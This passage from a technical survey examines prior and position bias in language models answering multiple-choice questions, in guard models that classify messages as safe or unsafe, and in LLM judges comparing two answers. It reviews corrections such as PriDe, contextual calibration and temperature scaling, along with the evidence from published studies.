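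PriDe takes less computation than rotating the options in every question, but it was less effective on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. PriDe lowered the average RStd of the 20 models by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3, while rotating every question lowered RStd by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe can also increase the bias of a model that had little to begin with. On MMLU, it raised Llama 2 70B's RStd from 4.1 to 5.7, though it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5 to 2.8. A prior estimated on one group of subjects generally worked on others, though accuracy could drop slightly if the subjects were very different.

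PriDe needs probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers for each prompt and counting the letters. *GYROval* calls reordering the options the only viable remedy when a company returns just text. Sampling is another, but it would usually cost more than reordering.

### Answers that still change with the order

PriDe applies one average prior to every question. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, examined what this leaves uncorrected, using 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They ran each question in all its rotations and counted how often each letter was the answer. If a model always chooses the same text, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions whose answer changes can make the counts uneven, which leads to an exact formula:

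spread of the letter shares = flip rate × skew

The spread is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. A question flips if the model chooses a different text when the options are rotated, and the skew is the same standard deviation for only the questions that flip. Suppose a model chooses the same text in every rotation for 80 out of 100 four-option questions and always answers A to the other 20. Over four rotations, A gets 160 of the 400 answers and each other letter gets 80. The spread is 0.087, which is the flip rate (0.20) times the skew (0.433). A model that flips on 60 questions with a skew of only 0.144 would have the same spread.

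Ok and colleagues found that PriDe lowers the skew but hardly changes the flip rate, because nearly as many questions become unstable as become stable. If every question had the same prior and PriDe estimated it perfectly, all the flips would disappear, so at least one of these assumptions must be false.

They compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in its given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option text, and picks the text with the largest product. In a four-option question, reversing the order moves the text under A to D and the text under B to C. A steady decline in preference from A to D therefore cancels out, but a preference for A and D over B and C remains. The table shows the results for questions with at least three options. The second column gives the average gap between a model's accuracy when every correct answer is under its best letter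 and its accuracy when every correct answer is under its worst.

| Method | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two methods have similar accuracy gaps, but reversal also removed about a third of the flips and left fewer cases where two models swapped ranks because the options moved. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that many of the answers that became stable were wrong, so a low flip rate is not evidence that a model knows more. Flips were most common on questions where the model's two most probable options were close in probability, because even a small offset can then decide the answer.

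Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025) proposed another remedy, which uses LoRA fine-tuning and majority voting. A majority vote picks the option text chosen most often across several orders, so it needs no probabilities, but like reversal it could make a wrong answer more consistent. Guda and colleagues also found that PriDe lowered RStd on average but raised other measures of bias. A 2026 method by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues accounts for reordering while training the model by reinforcement learning.

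None of these remedies helps when the options themselves reveal the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on 400 legal questions, showing them only the options and putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaging over the positions changed the models' scores by at most 2.2 percentage points, so their success did not depend on where the correct answers were.

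### When the first token is not the answer

These corrections assume that the letter probabilities reflect the answer the model would give. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* by checking whether the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was true on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. On the rest, the most likely token began something else, such as a sentence.

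Replies that open with the word "A" can also be mistaken for a token bias toward the letter A. The prior that PriDe estimates would include this effect, but preventing it would still be better.

When a model rarely starts its reply with a letter, one remedy is to begin the reply for it with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the next token. On MMLU, this raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and the accuracy of the ordinary first-token readout from 63.1% to 68.4%. The modest gain in accuracy shows that the letter probabilities often already favored the right answer, even when the model was unlikely to write a letter. Accuracy rose far more for Gemma 2 9B, from 33.9% to 72.1%.

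The pre-written opening raised all eight models' accuracy, averaged over 14 datasets, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Confidence calibration generally improved too. Instructing the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. This raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU to 70.2%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 90.2% to 78.7%, whereas the pre-written opening raised it to 94.7%.

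The opening does not always work. With it, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, began with a valid letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, up from 10.7%. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a set of moral stories fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. When the opening does help, it seems to fix the format rather than improve recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) used a similar opening for questions without listed options, and accuracy changed by less than one point in each of three tests.

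### Models that reason before answering

Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step did little to reduce its bias. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, its RStd fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Warning it that the options had been shuffled did not help either.

The effect is larger in most newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving all the correct answers in MMLU to one letter. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points. The models' built-in thinking mode was off in these runs. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning.

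| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, 5 examples | Step by step, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Reasoning reduced the gap in most cases, often to less than 4 points. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as reasoning did not change its gap without examples and widened it with them. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased, but the direct answers only weakly support this. Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V4 had larger gaps than Qwen3 8B, with and without examples. The clearest difference is between the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the others.

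Gaps were often larger in other languages than in English, even when models reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B had one of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages. A model with a small gap in English may therefore have a large one in another language.

Li and colleagues call models with a thinking mode, which write long reasoning before they answer, "nearly immune" to position bias. Their evidence from exam questions comes from two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. With thinking on, V3.2's accuracy varied less with which letter was correct. V4 had little bias even without thinking, and thinking lowered its overall accuracy.

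A model can also be equally accurate whichever letter is correct and still change its answers when the correct option moves. If it got a different 10% of the questions wrong for each of the four placements, with no overlap, its accuracy would be 90% every time and the gap would be zero, but its answer would change on 40% of the questions. Li and colleagues do not report how often answers changed. Outside exams, *Tampered ML* (2026) found that models that reason before choosing between two research designs often changed their choice when the order of the designs was reversed.

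## Guard models that label text safe or unsafe

Prior bias is harder to tell from correct answers in a guard model than in a model answering multiple-choice exam questions. The correct answer to an exam question can appear under any letter, so a lean toward one letter is always an error. A guard model's lean toward "safe" may be correct, because most messages that people send to chatbots are safe, and so is an empty message.

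Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, is typical. Its prompt contains a conversation, a list of unsafe categories and an instruction to check the conversation for unsafe content. The model replies "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a category. A first-token readout of these two words gives the probability of "unsafe". The category comes after the verdict, so it doesn't affect this probability.

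Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. Six of the models can classify both users' messages and chatbots' replies: WildGuard, three generations of Llama-Guard, and the "Defensive" and "Permissive" versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard. The other three, MD-Judge and two HarmBench classifiers, classify only replies.

### Expected calibration error

The researchers measured confidence calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. A verdict's confidence is the probability that the guard gave to the answer it chose. For N verdicts, the formula is:

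ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 72 right, and gives 20 verdicts with 65% confidence and gets 11 right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

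Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. For messages, the first Llama-Guard had the highest average ECE, 28.5%. For replies, the average ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. ECE also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies. On replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training), Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% when the chatbot was Llama 2 and 49.4% when it was Solar. These subsets had only 69 and 45 replies, so chance may explain part of the gap.

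### What guards answer when there is nothing to judge

Liu and colleagues tested the guards for a prior bias by replacing the message with a single space, then with the word "unsafe". To test how the guards label replies, they replaced both the message and the reply with a space. The table shows the probability (%) that the guards gave to the label "safe".

| Guard model | Blank message | Blank message and reply | The word "unsafe" |
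|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 83.5 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 90.5 | 98.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-Guard | 75.5 | 73.1 | 18.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | 53.1 | 16.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 98.8 | – |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 91.7 | – |
| MD-Judge | – | 89.3 | – |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual bias persists in guard models even after instruction tuning, and that one word can make many of them confidently answer "unsafe". The second claim is too strong. The word shifted the log-odds toward "unsafe" by 1.4 to 2.9 in all six models, but reversed the verdicts of only Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive. Aegis-Guard-Defensive had already labelled the blank message unsafe, and the other three still gave "safe" the higher probability.

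The first claim depends on how a guard should label a blank message. Contextual calibration assumes an even split between the labels, which is plausible for film reviews because a blank review is neither positive nor negative. But a message is safe if it contains nothing unsafe, so a perfect guard would label a blank message "safe" with near certainty. By this standard, WildGuard and Llama-Guard2 gave the best answers to the blank message and Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave the worst. *Task Calibration* makes a similar argument about entailment questions with a missing text.

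If the log-odds of "unsafe" are written as evidence + offset, the evidence from a blank message is strongly negative rather than zero. A guard with no offset and one with a large offset toward "safe" would both score the message close to 100% "safe", so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Treating the whole score as bias has drastic results. On a blank message, Llama-Guard2 gives 98.9% to "safe" and 1.1% to "unsafe". Suppose it then gives a real message a 3% probability of being unsafe. Contextual calibration divides by the blank scores:

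0.03 / 0.011 = 2.73 for "unsafe"

0.97 / 0.989 = 0.98 for "safe"

Dividing by their sum gives 2.73 / (2.73 + 0.98) = 0.74, so a message that the guard rated 97% safe becomes 74% unsafe. The correction lowers the threshold for blocking a message from 50% to 1.1%. It lowers WildGuard's threshold to 0.5% but raises Aegis-Guard-Defensive's to 70.6%, which makes that guard more lenient.

Some guards seem to need a lower threshold on real text. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the F1 scores of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. For Llama Guard 3, the blank message implies almost the same threshold, 0.095, but the blank message and reply together imply 0.012, which would be much too low. The match for the blank message alone could be a coincidence, especially since the threshold with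 the best F1 also depends on how many of the test messages are unsafe.

### Verdicts on replies that depend on the message

Guard models also have no fixed baseline when they classify replies. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe user messages and followed each with a blank reply. Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe messages and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The averages were 62.1% and 29.0% for the first version of Llama-Guard, and 63.0% and 21.5% for the second. Because a blank reply is harmless whatever the user asked, the researchers infer that these guards partly classify the message even when they should be classifying the reply.

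When both the message and the reply were blank, Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" 98.8%. A blank reply therefore implies three very different offsets for the same guard, and no single constant could correct all three.

The problem also occurs with real replies. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe message and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe message, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate prompt templates for messages and replies. Separate templates look like a good remedy, but a guard that rarely flags anything would also do well on this test, and ShieldGemma misses many violations.

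Harmless text can shift verdicts the other way, toward "safe". Some chatbots retrieve documents to help them answer, and a guard may receive these along with the user's query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding five harmless Wikipedia documents changed about 14% of verdicts on safe queries and a similar share on unsafe ones, generally in that direction. The guards may treat encyclopaedic text as evidence of safety, or they may default to "safe" when the input is more complicated. Only the second would be a prior bias in the strict sense, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

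### What the corrections did

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections. The first was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T. With T = 2, log-odds of +3 become +1.5, and a probability of 95% becomes 82%. One normally chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled examples. This penalty is largest for confident errors. Liu and colleagues chose T using XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics and 200 unsafe ones, and applied the same T to all the other benchmarks.

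Contextual calibration used a space as the blank input. Batch calibration, which treats the average prediction as the bias, used each entire test set as the batch. The table shows the average ECE (%) for messages. The first four columns of figures cover all seven test sets. The last two columns average the published results for the five sets that contain both safe and unsafe messages.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Uncorrected, mixed sets | Contextual, mixed sets |
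|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

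Contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues call it "impressively effective" for messages. But two of the seven test sets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only unsafe messages. On such a set, a guard that labels every message unsafe with 100% confidence has an ECE of zero.

WildGuard roughly followed this pattern. With its threshold at 0.5%, its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two unsafe sets. On the OpenAI Moderation set, where 69% of messages are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. When the two unsafe sets are excluded, contextual calibration improves the average for only two of the six guards. Contextual calibration also reduced the error on jailbreak messages from an average of 50.8% to 43.9%, but these messages are attempts to obtain harmful replies, so a shift toward "unsafe"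 would also reduce the error on them.

The Aegis-Guard results are the best evidence for contextual calibration. After calibration, the Defensive version's ECE was within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Permissive version's on all eleven test sets for messages and replies. The two versions may therefore differ mainly by a constant offset, which the blank input measured well. The correction also fixed the Defensive version's clear mistake of calling a blank message unsafe.

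Batch calibration increased the average error for all six guards. Liu and colleagues suspect that unequal class sizes distorted its estimates, and the results on the unsafe sets support this. On the HarmBench prompts, WildGuard's average prediction was correctly close to "unsafe", but batch calibration treated this as bias and raised the ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%.

For replies, the average ECE (%) over four test sets was:

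| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
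| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that a blank input gives a poor estimate of a guard's bias when the real inputs are several sentences long. A simpler explanation is that a blank exchange is safe, so answering "safe" isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The five guards that gave "safe" a probability of at least 89% on the blank exchange also had the largest increases in error, which ranged from 6.6 to 21.9 points.

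Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on replies for every guard except MD-Judge, which was less overconfident to begin with. A temperature chosen on one dataset can therefore help on others, although the gains were mostly small. Labelled examples similar to the test data worked better. With 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama-Guard3's ECE on WildGuardMix messages fell from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the temperature chosen on XSTest lowered it only to 20.4%.

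### A low calibration error can hide missed violations

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure how many unsafe messages a guard model misses. ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot, 87% of them harmless. Llama-Guard's ECE on it was 11.0%, one of its lowest, but the model missed 53.0% of the toxic messages. The average error was low because the model did well on the harmless majority.

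Liu and colleagues also report how often the three Llama-Guard models flagged safe messages and missed unsafe ones. On WildGuardMix, Llama-Guard3 flagged 4.4% of the safe messages and missed 34.9% of the unsafe ones, while the first Llama-Guard flagged 2.4% and missed 60.9%. These rates are consistent with a bias toward answering "safe", but they could also mean that the unsafe messages were harder to recognise. In either case, a lower threshold for flagging would catch more unsafe messages but also flag more safe ones.

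*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models and four guards on seven benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Among the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Temperature scaling reduced the six general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their verdicts.

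The guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but some missed more. These are Hu's results for the four guards, leaving out a benchmark of moral judgements that they were not designed for:

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
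| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |

WildGuard and Aegis were each trained on data that overlapped with one benchmark, which gave them an advantage. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses may come from the policy rather than prior bias.

The general-purpose models chose between (A), which flagged the item, and (B), which did not. Hu swapped the two letters for four of the models on three benchmarks. On moral judgements, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. Hu attributes an answer-position bias to OLMo and Gemma-2-9B, because the balance between their misses and false alarms reversed in some cases. But Llama-3.1-8B also changed greatly, flagging 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with the original letters and 33% after the swap. Much of its apparent strictness was a preference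 for (A). Testing with a blank input alone would not have shown this, because "flag" and "(A)" are the same answer there.

### Newer guards

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 on seven benchmarks. WildGuard had 10.9% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%. (Their figure for Qwen3Guard confirms that one can obtain probabilities from it, despite the complaint by Wang and Li.)

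Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest ECE, 8.75%. It doesn't predict the label from the text. The software masks parts of the message and measures how well the model can restore them when told that the message is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe:

score = log p(message | unsafe) − log p(message | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". The model never has to produce either label, so a preference for writing one word over the other can't directly affect the score. An empty message has nothing to restore, so its score is zero, which is an even split between "safe" and "unsafe". That result would pass the test used in contextual calibration, but it is needlessly uncertain for a harmless input.

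Some recent guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, which can leave an operator with little room to adjust the threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of "unsafe" at different points in the reasoning. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. With a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning kept much of the benefit of each.

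Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without reasoning, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The two guards differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Chegini and colleagues.

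Other guards apply rules that the operator writes. OpenAI released two of these on 29 October 2025, and its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as open-weight models that reason from a supplied policy. Mozilla.ai's software leaves the score empty for these models because they return only a verdict, according to its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*. Because the weights are public, a developer could still read the verdict probabilities after the reasoning, as Chegini and colleagues did with other models.

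There is little evidence on the calibration of such guards. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares several of them mainly by F1. *UniGuard* (2026) includes PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-8B, two guards trained to detect policy violations, in a calibration comparison. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard on a different task, which is to estimate from the first 5 to 20 tokens of a reply how often the finished reply would be unsafe. None of these studies appears to report what a guard with a written policy answers when the message is blank.

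The closest equivalent keeps the message but removes the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this on DynaGuard-8B and on Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning. Without any rules, all three defaulted to "safe", and their F1 scores, which had ranged from 26.9% to 56.6%, fell below 6%. "Safe" may be the correct answer here, as it may be for a blank message, because a message can't violate a policy that has no rules.

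A second test in *LPG* removed only the rules that an unsafe message violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" for 64% of these messages without reasoning and 82% with it, but DynaGuard, the only specialised guard of the three models, did so for 36%. DynaGuard evidently continued to flag many messages for reasons other than the rules in its prompt. Removing the entire policy had not exposed this tendency toward "unsafe".

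## Judges that compare two answers

The order in which two answers are listed has no bearing on which is better, so researchers can test a judge for position bias without knowing the better answer. The swap test shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts how often its choice changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied this test to early judges, using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same questions. All the judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer.

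If the judge has to name a winner, its choice changes only when it picks the same slot in both orders. Let F be the share of pairs where it picks the first slot twice, and S the share where it picks the second slot twice. Then:

flip rate = F + S

share of verdicts for the first slot = 0.5 + (F − S) / 2

Suppose a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and picks the first slot both times on a share F of pairs and the second slot both times on a share S. A judge with F = 20% and S = 0 gives 60% of its verdicts to the first slot, while one with F = S = 10% gives it 50%. Both judges change their preferred answer with the order on 20% of pairs. Studies that report only the first-slot share or only the flip rate can therefore seem to disagree when they don't.

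As with exam questions, flips are most common when the choice is close. Suppose a judge's offset toward the first slot is 0.5 in log-odds. If the evidence favours one answer by 2, that answer wins in both positions, with 2.5 in the first slot and 1.5 in the second. If the evidence favours it by only 0.3, it wins in the first slot with 0.8 but loses in the second with −0.2. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern for judges. A judge that gets better at telling answers apart will flip less, even if its offset stays the same.

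### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues ran the swap test in October 2026 on seven judges that write text and eight typed decision models. They took 439 questions from CALM, an older benchmark of judge biases. The questions originally came from public datasets for preference training, and each had a preferred and a rejected answer. CALM always listed the better answer first, which would make a judge biased toward the first slot look accurate, so the researchers put the better answer first in only half of the pairs. The prompt told every judge to ignore the order. The text-writing judges gave a short explanation before the verdict, while the typed models returned only probabilities.

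Some judges also change their verdict when they receive exactly the same prompt again. To allow for this, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and calculated an excess:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by repetition

In their example, a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and the swap alone would change 20. Chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts change in all, which is 16 more than the 10 that change by chance. The measure can therefore understate a bias, but it doesn't overstate one as long as chance changes are equally common on swapped and repeated prompts.

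The table shows the results per 100 verdicts, with 95% intervals for the excess.

| Judge | Type | Changed by swap | Changed by repetition | Excess | Slot favoured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text, 2024 | 41 | 4.1 | 37 (32 to 42) | First |
| GPT-4o | Text, 2024 | 26 | 4.6 | 21 (17 to 25) | First |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Text, 2026 | 5 | 1.8 | 3 (1 to 5) | Neither |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Text, 2026 | 7 | 3.6 | 3 (1 to 6) | Neither |
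| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text, 2026 | 4 | 3.0 | 1 (−1 to 3) | Neither |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Text, 2026 | 15 | 8.9 | 6 (2 to 10) | First, slightly |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text, 2026 | 15 | 9.3 | 6 (2 to 9) | Neither |
| Jev | Typed | 10 | 1.8 | 8 (6 to 11) | Second, slightly |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed | 8 | 0.0 | 8 (5 to 10) | Neither |
| D1 | Typed | 13 | 0.2 | 12 (9 to 16) | First |
| Clef | Typed | 14 | 0.0 | 14 (11 to 17) | Second |
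| Solar Decide | Typed | 24 | 9.5 | 15 (11 to 20) | First |
| Kev | Typed | 19 | 0.0 | 19 (15 to 23) | Second |
| Clef Flash | Typed | 19 | 0.0 | 19 (16 to 23) | Second |
| Tev1 | Typed | 24 | 0.0 | 24 (20 to 29) | Second |

The excess is at most 6 for the 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for the 2024 judges. All eight typed models have a larger excess than any text-writing judge of 2026, but a smaller one than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity Decider flips on 8% of pairs without favouring either slot overall, so subtracting the same constant from all its log-odds would not help.

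Lukassen and colleagues conclude that position bias has almost disappeared from the newest text-writing judges. But they count an excess as a bias only if its whole interval lies above 5, and the intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 extend up to 10 and 9, so those two judges could still have a moderate bias.

The gap between the two kinds of judge also looks smaller in one direct comparison, between Clef and Qwen3.8-27B, the model Cloudflare built it on. The swap changed about as many verdicts for Clef (13.9%) as for Qwen (14.8%), so a single verdict from Qwen is no more dependable than one from Clef. The swap adds more changes for Clef, relative to repeating the same input, only because Qwen changes many verdicts even when the input stays the same.

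The study can't show why the typed models are more sensitive to order. They differ from text-writing judges in their fine-tuning, the form of the request, the lack of an explanation and the readout, and the design does not separate the effects of these differences.

It also doesn't explain the decline between 2024 and 2026. The written explanation can't be responsible, because GPT-4o gave one too. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since three of the five newer judges ran without it. Fewer pairs may be close calls for the newer judges, which chose the preferred answer on 72 to 80% of the original prompts, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. But Jev chose it on 78% and still had an excess of 8, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. It is also hard to know how typical the 2024 judges were, since there were only two.

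### A larger audit with mixed results

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the first slot's share of verdicts and one half. Grouped by release date, their figures are:

| Released | Judges | Median bias | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.045 to 0.058 |
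| 2025 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.002 to 0.192 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.004 to 0.083 |

Six of the eight judges from 2026 had a smaller bias than any from 2024, which is evidence that bias has declined. But it rose in OpenAI's main models, from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that three models designed to reason, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini did. They had switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable, so these models might be less biased in normal use.

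GPT-4o's bias of 0.045 is also much smaller than in the October comparison. In that study, moving an answer from the second slot to the first made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points more likely to choose it, which corresponds to 0.11 on this scale. The two studies used different pairs and prompts, and either could explain the difference.

Flip rates depend on how difficult the pairs are. Across 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. These two judges also agreed best with JudgeBench's answer key, so they may have found few of its pairs hard to decide.

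Even the direction of the bias can change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini tended to favour the second position in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of text summaries. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used only 29 questions, it usually preferred the first answer on 21 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, but a very strong one in *BayesJudge*. There, the order of the answers affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the second position both times in 794 of these, and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias on the same data. The decline is therefore plausible for strong judges, but a judge with low bias on one task may not have low bias on another.

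Repeating a prompt can't replace the swap test, because a judge that always picked the first slot would agree with itself perfectly. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues re-ran, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest agreement with itself (0.992) and the largest position bias (0.192).

### Forcing a verdict from the first token

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that the method used to read a judge's verdict can create much of the measured bias. The researchers tested five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench and on LLMBar, a set of short instruction-following tasks. They instructed each model to answer with exactly one character, then compared a first-token readout of the two allowed verdicts, such as "X" and "Y", with the verdict in the model's full reply.

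On JudgeBench, the three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict for 12 to 49% of pairs in at least one order of the two answers. For Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the share was under 3%. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 lowered Qwen3 8B's share from 49% to 32%, and on LLMBar that model always started with a verdict. Llama almost always started with a verdict when comparing answers, although it rarely started with a letter on exam questions.

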